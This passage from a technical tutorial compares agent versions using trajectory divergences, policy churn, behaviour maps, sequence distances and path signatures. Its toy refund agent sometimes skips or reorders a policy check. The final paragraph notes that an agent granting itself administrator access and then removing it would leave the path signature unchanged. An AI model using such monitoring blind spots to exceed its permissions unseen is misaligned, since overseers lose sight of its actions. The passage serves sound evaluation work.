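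A small trajectory divergence also limits how much the success rate can change. *Pinsker's inequality* bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and the success rates of two versions cannot differ by more than that distance. With 20 steps and an average divergence of 0.001 nats per step, the total divergence is 0.02 nats, so the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Two versions with a large divergence can have very different success rates or the same one.

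### Policy churn

Reinforcement learning offers an extreme case of choices changing without any change in performance. A value-based agent trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action in each state, and its greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari video games. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly the greedy policies of such agents change during training.

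DQN keeps an older copy of its network to stabilise learning. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks when the copy was exactly one update behind, using states from the agent's stored experience. In a typical run, the greedy action changed in about 10% of states after a single update. For DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN that updates on batches of only 32 recorded transitions, the average over 15 games was about 9%. For R2D2, an agent with a larger network and a different training method, it was about 6%. When Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

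Much of this change is unrelated to improvement. Late in training on the game Pong, when performance no longer changed, about 5% of greedy actions still changed per update. If 10% change per update, then over 10 million updates the greedy action changes about a million times in an average state. The distance between the first policy and the last, averaged over any fixed set of states, can never exceed 1. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions, but when actions change back and forth this often, that sum is too large to be a useful limit.

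Near ties between actions explain some of the churn. A learning method that widens the gap between the best action and the second best reduced churn substantially. Churn also dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues replaced deep learning with a linear function partway through training. They concluded that the likely cause is noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Most switches were between actions with different effects, so interchangeable actions were not the main cause. Different sequences of actions can still lead to the same place, as when one agent goes up and then left and another goes left and then up.

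Schaul and colleagues also suggested that churn is useful because it makes the agent try different actions. Agents often learned well without any deliberately added randomness, but many failed once churn was also removed from their behaviour. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, emphasise the drawbacks instead. They define churn as the change in a network's outputs on inputs outside the current training batch, and they found it both in value-based methods and in methods that learn action probabilities directly. One of the latter, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update may move the policy, but it applies the limit only to states in the batch, so churn can move the policy past that limit on other states.

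Their remedy is to draw a second batch and penalise changes in the network's outputs on it. This reduced churn and improved returns in most of their tests. On a simulated four-legged walker, PPO with networks four times the usual width reached an average return of 4,917 with the penalty and 3,014 without it. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent kept most of churn's benefit for exploration even when the network choosing its actions was refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates, which suggests that ordinary training produces far more churn than exploration needs.

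A disagreement rate of 10% between two checkpoints from the same training run is therefore weak evidence of a change in skill. Recording the gap between the two best actions with each disagreement would show whether the agent reversed a near tie or changed a clear preference.

### Placing agents on a map

Measuring trajectory divergences directly takes a lot of computation when there are many agents. Every agent has to run and to score every other agent's trajectories, so the number of scorings grows with the square of the number of agents. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa and colleagues propose an approximation that takes less computation. It gives each agent a position computed from one shared set of recorded trajectories.

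The method starts with $N$ reference trajectories from any source, with $M$ steps in total. At each step, the agent's harness builds its usual input from the recorded history. The model does not generate an action. It reads the recorded one, and the developer notes the log-probability that the model assigned to it, a procedure known as *teacher forcing*. For agent $i$ at step $t$ of trajectory $r$, this gives

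$$\ell_{i,rt} = \ln \pi_i(a_{rt} \mid h_{rt}).$$

The next step is *centring*, which subtracts the agent's own average $\bar\ell_i$ from each value. What remains shows which recorded actions the agent finds relatively likely or unlikely, regardless of how probable it finds the recordings overall. Dividing by $\sqrt{M}$ gives the agent's coordinates, $z_i = (\ell_{i,rt} - \bar\ell_i)/\sqrt{M}$, with one coordinate for each recorded step. If $\bar T$ is the average trajectory length, the estimate of the trajectory divergence between agents $i$ and $j$ is

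$$\hat K = \frac{\bar T}{2}\,\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the only reference trajectory is L P R M. The old version gives each action probability 0.9, and the new version does the same except that it gives the policy check 0.1. Before the division by $\sqrt{M}$, the old version's centred values are all zero and the new version's are 0.55, −1.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The mean squared difference is 0.905, and multiplying by $4/2$ gives an estimate of 1.81 nats. If each step has only two possible actions and the versions differ only after L, which the old version chooses first in 90% of episodes, the true divergence is $0.9 \times 1.76 = 1.58$ nats, and the estimate is this close partly by luck.

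The formula works because, for two similar distributions, the KL divergence is approximately half the average squared log-ratio. If the old version takes an action with probability 0.9 and the new one with 0.89, this approximation is within 3% of the true value. If the new version's probability is 0.001, the approximation gives 21.1 nats, but the true value is 5.9.

Fujikawa and colleagues also test trajectory coordinates, which add up the log-probabilities over each trajectory before centring. Squaring these sums multiplies together differences from separate steps, so the error bound grows with the square of the episode length, rather than in proportion to length as it does for step coordinates.

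### When the error bound holds

The bound rests on two main assumptions. At every history that either agent or the reference set can reach, both agents must have the same set of possible actions, and the log-ratio of their probabilities must never exceed some number $\varepsilon$ in size. The total variation distance between each agent's trajectories and the reference distribution must also be at most $\lambda$. If no episode is longer than $T_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error of $\hat K$ is at most

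$$T_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{4} + \frac{\lambda}{2} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\delta)}{2N}}\right) + \frac{\mu^2}{2\bar T},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over reference trajectories of the summed log-ratio. The term with $\mu$ is the price of centring. If one version gave every recorded action exactly half the probability that the other did, their coordinates would be identical.

The same assumptions already imply that the true divergence is at most $T_{\max}\varepsilon^2/2$, so the bound adds information only if the bracket is well below one half. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (which allows probabilities to differ by about 22%), $\lambda = 0.1$ and a confidence of 95%, the bracket is 0.31 for 500 reference trajectories and 0.15 for 10,000. The guarantee therefore requires a large reference set to be informative, even for very similar versions.

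### What the map predicted

Different language models are usually much further apart than the assumptions allow, so Fujikawa and colleagues checked the distances experimentally. Eight models attempted 1,000 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. All eight completed runs on 988 of them, which gave 7,904 trajectories, and every model scored every trajectory. From these scores, the researchers directly measured the divergence between the models in each of the 28 pairs, averaged over both directions. The map's step estimates ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as these measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation for the trajectory estimates was 0.94.

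The step estimates exceeded the measured divergence by a median factor of 7.5, and the trajectory estimates by a factor of 74. More data did not improve the step estimates, whose median factor stayed between 7.5 and 7.6 as the number of reference trajectories rose from 100 to 3,200.

The correlation of 0.95 was also measured under favourable conditions, because the reference set consisted of the eight models' own runs. With references from only two of the models, the correlation was 0.88. This setup is closer to the intended use, in which a new agent never has to run.

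Fujikawa and colleagues used those references, 500 trajectories with 10,388 steps, to place 100 open-weight models on one map, then predicted each model's success rate from the other 99. On new ALFWorld tasks, predictions from a model's nearest neighbours on the map had a correlation of 0.88 with the true rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from parameter count. The neighbours also gave better predictions than parameter count on a test of function calling, but worse ones on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, where the correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.64 for parameter count.

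Fujikawa and colleagues also tested whether neighbours on the map act alike, which is more relevant to measuring behaviour. Each model ran the tasks itself, and they compared the action sequences by edit distance, by pairs of adjacent actions and by two other measures. On ALFWorld, a model's five nearest neighbours on the map were closer to it in edit distance than the remaining models were, by 0.88 standard deviations. The figure was 0.65 for the five models with the most similar success rates, so the map contained information about behaviour that the success rates did not. On the other three benchmarks, the two groups were about equally close to the model. The similarity also faded with distance on the map and had disappeared by about the thirtieth neighbour. The map can therefore identify agents that act alike, but Fujikawa and colleagues do not claim that it measures how different two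 distant agents are.

### Two versions of one agent

Two versions of an agent that differ only by a light round of fine-tuning might be close enough for the error bound, but $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all relevant histories and actions, so a small average change is not enough. If the update makes one action 20 times less likely in one situation, $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3. Adding a tool that only the new version can call violates the requirement that both versions have the same set of actions. If the update replaces the language model, the two versions are comparable to the eight models in the experiment, where the order of the distances was informative but their size was not. The 100 models include successive training stages of the same model, from the Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 families, but Fujikawa and colleagues report no separate results for them.

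Changing the harness can shift behaviour just as much. Fujikawa and colleagues combined 12 models with 12 harnesses on *τ-bench* and tested whether adding the shifts caused by single components predicts the shift caused by using them together. For pairs of components, the predicted and measured shifts pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. On ALFWorld the median was 0.63, and the typical prediction error was about as large as the shift itself. A team that adds retrieval of old steps and a planning stage in one release therefore cannot rely on separate measurements of the two to predict their combined effect.

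A developer comparing just two versions has little reason to use the approximation. They can run both on the same tasks, score each set of trajectories with both versions, and average the log-ratios to estimate the divergence in each direction. The map becomes useful for a long series of releases, since each new release needs only one pass over a fixed reference set. The developer could then rank updates by how much they changed the agent's behaviour in the recorded situations.

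Both methods require the log-probability of a given text, which many commercial providers do not return, so Fujikawa and colleagues could place only open-weight models on their map. A developer who builds on a closed model can still sample actions from each version at the same recorded histories and count disagreements, or run both versions and compare their action sequences.

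## Aligning two action sequences

The simplest way to compare two recorded action sequences is to count the actions in each and ignore their order. Other methods align the two sequences, and their results depend on which differences the developer allows the alignment to compensate for.

### Counting actions

Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of each action in two episodes, and let $m = (p+q)/2$ be their average. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

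$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m),$$

and the *Jensen–Shannon distance* is its square root. With logarithms to base 2, both lie between 0 and 1. Neither can be infinite, because $m$ gives a positive share to every action that occurs in either episode.

The distance between L P R M and L R P M is 0, because each action makes up one quarter of both sequences. If the new version skips the check and does L R M, the divergence is 0.14 and the distance is 0.37.

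*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) use the divergence, while Fujikawa and colleagues use the distance. Only the distance satisfies the triangle inequality. For the sequences L L, L M and M M, the divergence is 0.31 between each neighbouring pair and 1 between the first and last, which is more than the two smaller divergences added together. The corresponding distances are 0.56 and 1, which satisfy the inequality.

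Both measures use shares, so neither depends on the length of the sequence. An agent that does L L P P R R M M is at distance 0 from one that does L P R M, even though the first agent pays the customer twice.

Developers must also choose whether to compare shares task by task or pool the counts from all tasks first. Fujikawa and colleagues average the distances over tasks. *COGENT* (2026), which compares simulated users with human ones, pools the counts, so longer trajectories carry more weight. Pooling can hide a change. Suppose the old version does L P R M on one task and L R M on another, and the new version swaps the two sequences. The pooled distance is 0, while the average over tasks is 0.37.

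### Edit distance

The edit distance in Gonuguntla's study, before the division by length, is the *Levenshtein distance*: the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions between two sequences. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ actions of sequence $a$ and the first $j$ actions of sequence $b$. Then $D(i,0) = i$, $D(0,j) = j$, and

$$D(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,j-1) + c(a_i, b_j), \end{cases}$$

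where $c$ is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ. The first option deletes $a_i$, the second inserts $b_j$, and the third matches the two actions or substitutes one for the other. A program fills in the values row by row. For L P R M (down the side) and L R P M (along the top), it gets the following table.

| | start | L | R | P | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
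| **L** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **P** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **R** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **M** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the cell where P meets P, a deletion would give 2 + 1 and an insertion would give 1 + 1. Matching the two checks adds nothing to the 1 in the cell diagonally above, so the entry is 1, the smallest of the three. The answer, 2, is in the bottom right cell. For example, deleting P and inserting it again after R turns the first sequence into the second.

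Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives 0.5. Rabanser et al. and Fujikawa et al. normalise this way. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, also subtracts the result from one to get a similarity.

Some implementation choices can also hide changes. shadow-diff, a regression-testing tool for agents, computes the normalised distance between the tool calls in paired model responses and takes the median over all pairs, so the result is 0 if fewer than half of the pairs differ. *COGENT* uses a sequence distance that leaves out the end of the longer sequence if the shorter one has nothing to match it. The distance between L P R and L P R M is therefore 0, although the customer gets no message in the first case. As *COGENT* points out, the distance has to be read together with trajectory length and outcome.

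### Why one change gets different values

Fujikawa and colleagues also compare the sets of adjacent action pairs in two sequences. They use the *Jaccard distance*, which is the fraction of all distinct pairs that occur in only one of the two sets. L P R M contains the pairs LP, PR and RM, and L R P M contains LR, RP and PM. The sequences share no pairs, so the distance is 1, the maximum. *First-action disagreement* is 1 if the first actions differ and 0 if they are the same. It is 0 here because both versions start with L.

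The table compares L P R M with four possible new sequences on all four measures.

| New sequence | Action shares | Edit distance, normalised | Adjacent pairs | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L R P M (refunds before checking) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| P L R M (checks before looking up) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| L R M (never checks) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| L L P R M (looks up twice) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |

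The swap in the top row gets values from 0 to 1 because the measures count different things. It doesn't change how often each action occurs or which action comes first, but it moves two of the four actions. It also changes the pair the swapped actions form and the pairs they form with the actions before and after them, which are all the pairs in a four-step episode. In an episode of 50 different actions, the same swap gives a normalised edit distance of 0.04 and a pair distance of 0.12.

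None of these values measures harm. The version that never checks the policy has half the edit distance of the harmless sequence P L R M. For this reason, shadow-diff leaves rules such as "verify before refund" to a separate checker.

The measures can disagree about real agents too. Fujikawa and colleagues compared 100 models on TextWorld, a simulator of text adventures, and statistically removed the effects of success rate and model size from the distances between them. A model's five nearest neighbours on the map were then 0.23 standard deviations closer to it than the other models were when distance was based on adjacent pairs of actions, but 0.13 standard deviations further away when it was based on the first action.

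Averaging several measures hides such disagreements. Rabanser and colleagues define two scores for how consistently an agent repeats its own actions, one that ignores their order and one that accounts for it, then average them as part of an overall reliability index. For L R P M, the average of the divergence and the edit distance is 0.25, and for L R M it is 0.19. A developer who saw only these averages could not tell that the first version had reordered its steps and the second had dropped one.

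### Time warping and the Fréchet distance

Edit distance charges for every extra step. *Dynamic time warping*, which researchers first used to recognise spoken words, lets one step match several consecutive steps in the other sequence. It needs a gap $c(x, y)$ between single steps. For tool names the gap can be 0 or 1, as before, and for numbers it can be the absolute difference. With $W(0,0) = 0$ and all other border values infinite, the recursion is

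$$W(i,j) = c(a_i, b_j) + \min\{W(i-1,j),\; W(i,j-1),\; W(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Every step must match at least one step in the other sequence, and the distance is the smallest possible sum of the gaps between matched steps. For L L P R M against L P R M, both lookups match the single lookup, so warping gives 0, whereas the unnormalised edit distance is 1. Ignoring repetition in this way is useful if an agent repeatedly checks whether a job has finished, or if a robot follows the same path more slowly. It is risky for actions with lasting effects, because L P R R M is also at distance 0 from L P R M even though the agent has issued two refunds instead of one.

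The *discrete Fréchet distance* considers the same matchings but takes the largest gap in each instead of the sum:

$$F(i,j) = \max\big\{c(a_i, b_j),\; \min\{F(i-1,j),\, F(i,j-1),\, F(i-1,j-1)\}\big\},$$

with the same border values. For tool names with gaps of 0 or 1, the result is 0 if the sequences are the same apart from consecutive repeats and 1 otherwise, so the measure suits numerical data better.

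Suppose an old robot controller keeps to the centre of a corridor, with offsets of (0, 0, 0, 0) centimetres at four steps. One new version has offsets of (10, 10, 10, 10), and another has (0, 0, 30, 0). Their warping distances from the old version are 40 and 30, so the first new version seems to have changed more. Their Fréchet distances are 10 and 30, which makes the second the larger change. If the robot hits the wall at an offset of 25 centimetres, only the second version hits it. However, the Fréchet distance depends only on the largest gap between matched steps, so a version that stays 30 centimetres off centre throughout also gets 30.

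### Which measures are metrics

All of these measures are symmetric, but they differ on the other two conditions for a metric.

| Measure | Zero only for identical sequences | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Action shares (Jensen–Shannon distance) | no | yes |
| Adjacent pairs (Jaccard distance) | no | yes |
| First action | no | yes |
| Edit distance | yes | yes |
| Edit distance divided by the longer length | yes | no |
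| Time warping | no | no |
| Fréchet distance | no | yes |

Dividing edit distance by the length of the longer string can break the triangle inequality. Turning "ab" into "aba" takes one insertion, and turning "aba" into "ba" takes one deletion, so each distance is 1/3 and their sum is 2/3. Turning "ab" directly into "ba" takes two edits, and both strings have two letters, so the distance is 1. The route through "aba" is shorter because each edit is divided by three instead of two.

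Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* that a normalisation proposed by Marzal and Vidal in 1993 avoids this problem if every edit costs the same. It divides the number of edits by the number of operations, including the letters kept unchanged, and takes the smallest ratio. To turn "ab" into "ba", one can delete "a", keep "b" and insert "a", which is two edits in three operations. The direct distance is 2/3, the same as the detour. For L P R M and L R P M, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4.

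Fisman and colleagues discuss another normalisation, Li and Liu's $2D/(|a|+|b|+D)$, which needs only the ordinary edit distance $D$ and the two lengths. It gives the same values in these examples and is also a metric. However, it gives 2/3 for "aa" and "bb", which have nothing in common, while Marzal and Vidal's ratio gives 1.

Time warping violates the triangle inequality for the sequences (0), (0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The first is at distance 1 from the second, and the second is at distance 1 from the third. Between the first and the third, the single 0 has to match all three 1s, so the distance is 3, which is more than the sum of the other two. The Fréchet distance, which takes the largest gap instead of the sum, is 1 for all three pairs. Lemire (2008), in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound*, proves that it satisfies the triangle inequality.

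Under warping, two sequences at distance 0 can also be at different distances from a third. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives an example that also works with actions. The sequences L P and L P P are at distance 0, but L P is at distance 1 from L and L P P is at distance 2. Jain (2018), in *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance*, removes this inconsistency by collapsing consecutive repeats before warping, so that L P P becomes L P. The triangle inequality can still fail, and collapsing removes a second consecutive refund from the record.

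### When the triangle inequality matters

The triangle inequality limits the total drift over a series of releases, and fast algorithms for searching or clustering many versions often use it to skip comparisons. A developer who compares just two versions does not need it.

Suppose a program is searching for trajectories within 0.5 of "ab" under the normalised edit distance, and has already compared everything with "ba". The distance from "ba" is 1 for "ab" and 1/3 for "aba". If the triangle inequality held, "ab" and "aba" would be at least 2/3 apart, so the program discards "aba" without comparing it with "ab". Their actual distance is 1/3, so the program wrongly excludes "aba" from the results.

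The lack of consistency under repeats also affects clustering. Jain examines *k-means*, which repeatedly assigns each sequence to the nearest of $k$ averages and then recomputes the averages. Under warping, a cluster can have infinitely many equally good averages that differ only in how often they repeat a value. Each added repeat can increase the average's distance to other sequences but never reduce it, so fewer sequences may join that cluster in the next round. The grouping therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of average.

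How often the inequality fails depends on the data. According to the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), violations are infrequent for normalised edit distance when the sequences vary little in length. If all the sequences have the same length, violations are impossible, because every distance is divided by the same number. For warping, Lemire cites a test that found no violations in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. In simulations, Lemire also found none in 100,000 triples of random noise, but 20% of triples of random walks violated the inequality. A robot's position is the sum of its past movements, as in a random walk, so the result for voice recordings is weak evidence that violations are rare for robot paths.

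### Weights, swaps and steps in any order

Standard edit distance treats an extra lookup and an extra refund alike, but developers can give each action its own weight. Suppose inserting or deleting a lookup adds 0.1 to the distance, a policy check adds 1 and a refund adds 5, and a substitution adds as much as a deletion plus an insertion. L L P R M is then at distance 0.1 from L P R M, and L P R R M is at distance 5. Swapping P and R adds 2, because deleting the check and reinserting it after the refund gives the smallest total.

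The weighted distance remains a metric if all edit weights are positive, are the same in both directions and cannot be reduced by going through an intermediate action. However, Fisman and colleagues note that Marzal and Vidal's ratio, which normalises the distance, can violate the triangle inequality if deleting and inserting one particular action has a much lower weight than any other edit. Giving a lookup action a very low weight could cause this.

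Levenshtein distance has no operation for swapping two neighbours, so it counts a swap as two edits. To count it as one, developers can add a fourth option to the recursion, $D(i-2,j-2) + 1$, which applies when the last two actions of one sequence are the last two of the other in reverse. The distance between L P R M and L R P M then falls to 1. But this rule breaks the triangle inequality. P L is one swap away from L P, and L P is one insertion away from L R P, but the direct distance from P L to L R P is 3, because the recursion does not allow an insertion between two swapped actions. A more complicated recursion allows such insertions and satisfies the inequality.

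Counting a swap as one edit gives the harmful L R P M and the harmless P L R M the same edit distance. To tell them apart, the developer has to specify which steps can come in any order. A *partial order* lists the steps that must come before others and leaves the rest free. For refunds, it could require both L and P to come before R, and R before M. This permits L P R M and P L R M but not L R P M. The smallest edit distance from an episode to any permitted sequence is 0 for the first two and 2 for the third.

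That number measures departure from a procedure. To compare two versions with each other, the developer can first put each sequence into a standard form by replacing P L with L P until no P L is left. P L R M becomes L P R M, so its distance from the old version is 0. L R P M stays the same because the refund separates the lookup from the check, and its distance is still 2. The edit distance between standard forms is a pseudometric rather than a metric, because it is 0 for sequences that differ only in the order of interchangeable steps.

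Standard forms also require less computation. Ten steps that can come in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences, but putting one sequence into standard form only requires sorting the steps. However, the developer has to be sure the steps are interchangeable. If the right refund policy depends on the product, an agent that checks the policy before it looks up the order may read the wrong one.

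### Computing cost and choice of measure

Edit distance, warping and the Fréchet distance all require filling in a table, so the amount of computation grows with the product of the two sequence lengths. Comparing two 50-step episodes takes about 2,500 cells. Comparing 100 versions with each other on 50 tasks takes 247,500 such tables, or about 620 million cells, which a compiled program can fill in within seconds. A single comparison of two 100,000-token transcripts takes 10 billion cells. Lemire describes a common way to reduce the computation for warping by matching only steps whose positions differ by at most a fixed number, typically a tenth of the length. Action shares, adjacent pairs and first actions require no table and at most one pass through each sequence.

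The choice of measure depends mainly on what the developer wants to know:

- Action shares show whether the new version uses some tools more or less than the old one.
- Edit distance shows how much of the procedure changed. Marzal and Vidal's normalisation is the safer one for a long series of releases.
- Adjacent pairs show changes in local habits, such as what the agent does straight after a failed test.
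- First-action disagreement isolates a decision that both versions make from the same history, as long as their episodes start in the same state.
- Time warping compares the routes of robots that move at different speeds, and the Fréchet distance finds the largest departure from a route.

First-action disagreement uses only one decision from each episode, so it needs more tasks than measures that use the whole sequence. Fujikawa and colleagues split their tasks into random halves and checked whether both halves gave similar distances between models. The correlations were at least 0.85 on all four benchmarks for action shares, edit distance and adjacent pairs. For first-action disagreement, they ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 and were lowest on the benchmark with only 25 tasks.

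A measure that takes order into account isn't always more informative. Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether agreement between repeated runs predicts an agent's success, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. One of their measures compares only the sets of action types in two runs, ignoring order and repetition. It typically ranked among the best predictors, ahead of the measure based on edit distance, although the uncertainty in individual results was often large. This may be because many of these tasks can be done in several orders, while using the wrong tool or omitting a necessary one is more likely to cause failure.

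## Path signatures

A *path signature* converts a trajectory into a list of numbers that depends on the order of events. A developer can then compare two trajectories by the straight-line distance between their lists, without matching their steps as edit distance and time warping do. *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning* (Chevyrev and Kormilitzin, 2016) describes earlier uses on handwriting, sound and brain scans.

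### Increments and ordered pairs

The first step is to represent the trajectory as a *path*, a point that moves continuously through a space with one or more coordinates. Joining a robot's recorded positions with straight lines produces a path. A software agent has no position, but running totals of its actions can serve as coordinates.

For the refund agent, the path tracks the running counts of policy checks (P) and refunds (R). Both versions start at (0, 0). The old version does L P R M, so its point moves right to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1). The new version does L R P M, so its point moves up to (0, 1) and then right to (1, 1). The lookup (L) and the message (M) aren't counted, so they don't move the point.

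The *first level* of the signature contains the increments, which are the total changes in each coordinate. For a path $X$ that runs from time 0 to time $T$,

$$S^i = X^i_T - X^i_0.$$

Both versions have increments of 1 and 1, so their first levels are identical. For running totals, the first level contains the same information as a count of the actions.

The *second level* contains one number for every ordered pair of coordinates,

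$$S^{ij} = \int_0^T (X^i_t - X^i_0)\, dX^j_t.$$

This *iterated integral* adds up the small changes in coordinate $j$, each multiplied by how much coordinate $i$ has already changed. Only the refund step contributes to $S^{PR}$, because no other step changes the number of refunds. By then the old version has made one check, so $S^{PR} = 1$, while the new version has made none, so $S^{PR} = 0$. For $S^{PP}$, the same coordinate appears twice and rises steadily from 0 to 1, which gives $\int_0^1 u\,du = \tfrac12$.

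| | $S^P$ | $S^R$ | $S^{PP}$ | $S^{PR}$ | $S^{RP}$ | $S^{RR}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version (L P R M) | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| New version (L R P M) | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The two rows differ by 1 in two places, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

For running totals of two different actions, $S^{ij}$ is the number of pairs in which an $i$ comes before a $j$. An agent that makes three checks and then one refund has $S^{PR} = 3$. Each higher level integrates the previous one against a further coordinate. At the third level, for example, $S^{LPR}$ is the number of ways to pick a lookup, a later check and a still later refund from the episode. The signature is the infinite list of all these numbers, with a 1 at the front by convention.

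### Lévy area

Half the difference between the two orders of a pair is the *Lévy area*,

$$A^{ij} = \tfrac12\,(S^{ij} - S^{ji}).$$

The signed area is the area between the path and the straight line from its start to its end. For these two paths, area below the line counts as positive and area above it as negative. The old refund agent's path turns its corner below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the new agent's path turns above it. Each encloses a triangle of area ½, so the signed area is $+\tfrac12$ for the old agent and $-\tfrac12$ for the new one. An agent that sends both calls in one parallel step would move along the diagonal and have a signed area of 0. Two robots that pass an obstacle on opposite sides also have areas of opposite sign, even if they start and finish at the same points.

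The Lévy areas contain everything that the second level adds to the first. The sum $S^{ij} + S^{ji}$ equals $S^i S^j$, because every pair of actions occurs in one order or the other. In particular, $S^{ii}$ is half the square of $S^i$. The *log-signature* removes this redundancy at the second level and above. It is the logarithm of the signature, computed with the usual power series but with a product that depends on the order of its factors. Up to the second level, it consists of the increments and the Lévy areas. For a path with four coordinates, the log-signature therefore has 4 + 6 = 10 numbers up to this level, while the signature has 20.

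### How deep to go

In practice, a program computes the signature only up to some level $m$, the *truncation depth*. For a path with $d$ coordinates, level $k$ has $d^k$ numbers. If an agent has 20 tools and each tool is one coordinate, the signature has 421 numbers at depth two, including the leading 1, and 168,421 at depth four.

A signature truncated at a low level can miss changes in behaviour. For example, the episodes P R R P and R P P R each contain two checks (P) and two refunds (R). In both, the check comes before the refund in two of the four check-refund pairs and after it in the other two, so the first two levels of their signatures are identical. But in the second episode the agent issues a refund before making any check. The third level separates the episodes because the subsequence check, refund, check occurs twice in P R R P and never in R P P R.

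The table compares L P R M with five other sequences, using depth-two signatures of the running totals of all four actions. It also gives each sequence's time-warping distance from L P R M, with different actions counted as 1 apart.

| New sequence | Time warping | Signature, depth two |
|---|---|---|
| L R P M (refunds before checking) | 2 | 1.41 |
| P L R M (checks before looking up) | 2 | 1.41 |
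| L R M (never checks) | 1 | 2.06 |
| L L P R M (looks up twice) | 0 | 2.50 |
| L P R R M (refunds twice) | 0 | 2.50 |

The signature ranks these sequences in nearly the opposite order to time warping. Time warping ignores repeats, but when the path is built from running totals, a second lookup moves it one more unit. This raises the number of lookups in the signature and adds a pair with every later action. A second refund changes the signature in the same way.

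However, like edit distances, these distances don't measure harm. The repeated lookup and the repeated refund are equally far from the old version, and both are further from it than the missing policy check. In a 50-step episode, an extra lookup at the start would add a pair with each of the later steps, so the distance would be even larger. Developers usually have to rescale the coordinates before such numbers are useful.

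### Chen's identity

Computing a signature doesn't require evaluating the integrals one by one. *Chen's identity*, named after the mathematician Kuo-Tsai Chen, gives the signature of two joined paths as a product of their separate signatures,

$$S(X * Y) = S(X) \otimes S(Y).$$

Here $X * Y$ is the path that follows $X$ and then $Y$, and the product $\otimes$ joins labels in order, so that a term labelled $i$ times a term labelled $j$ contributes to the term labelled $ij$. At the second level, the identity becomes

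$$S^{ij}(X * Y) = S^{ij}(X) + S^i(X)\,S^j(Y) + S^{ij}(Y).$$

When an episode is split into two parts, each pair of actions lies in the first part, lies in the second, or has one action in each. For the old refund agent, let the first part $X$ be the check and the second part $Y$ be the refund. Neither part contains both actions, so $S^{PR} = 0 + 1 \times 1 + 0 = 1$. A program can therefore compute the signature in a single pass through the episode, starting with the first action and updating the signature after each later one.

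Chen's identity also means that the same change counts for more if it comes after a long shared history. Suppose both versions make 20 lookups before one does P R and the other R P. The distance at the second level is still 1.41, but at the third level it is 28.3, because each of the 20 lookups forms a triple with the swapped pair. Starting both paths at the first difference avoids this effect.

The identity also shows that no fixed depth can separate all sequences. P R R P and R P P R have the same signature up to depth two. Joining them in the two possible orders gives P R R P R P P R and R P P R P R R P, and expanding both products shows that their signatures agree up to depth three. Repeating the construction produces different sequences whose signatures agree to any chosen depth.

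### What signatures leave out

The full signature omits three kinds of information about a path. Each omission can be useful but can also hide a change that matters.

The signature does not depend on how fast a path is travelled or where it pauses. If two paths visit the same points in the same order but on different schedules, all their iterated integrals are equal. Mathematicians call this *invariance to time reparameterisation*. Two controllers that steer a robot along the same route at different speeds are therefore at distance 0, and so are two refund agents that differ only in that one waits an hour before it pays.

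*Bayesian Learning from Sequential Data using Gaussian Processes with Signature Covariances* (Toth and Oberhauser, 2020) compares this property to time warping. Whether a repeated action counts as a pause depends on the coordinates. If they are running totals, a repeated action moves the path and changes the signature. If each coordinate instead shows whether the agent is currently taking a particular action, a second refund straight after the first doesn't move the path, so it has no effect on the signature, just as it would have no effect under time warping.

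The starting position doesn't affect the signature either, because every integral uses changes from the start. The robot controller that keeps to the centre of a corridor and the new version that stays 10 centimetres to one side follow paths of the same shape, so their signatures are identical, although the Fréchet distance between the paths is 10 centimetres. To preserve the starting position, a developer can add a common origin to the start of every path, as Toth and Oberhauser do.

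Finally, following a path and then running it backwards gives the same signature as standing still. A robot could therefore enter a forbidden room and leave by exactly the same route without changing the signature of its positions. Similarly, a software agent might give itself administrator access and then remove it. If one coordinate records whether the agent has that access, it goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and the excursion does not affect the signature.

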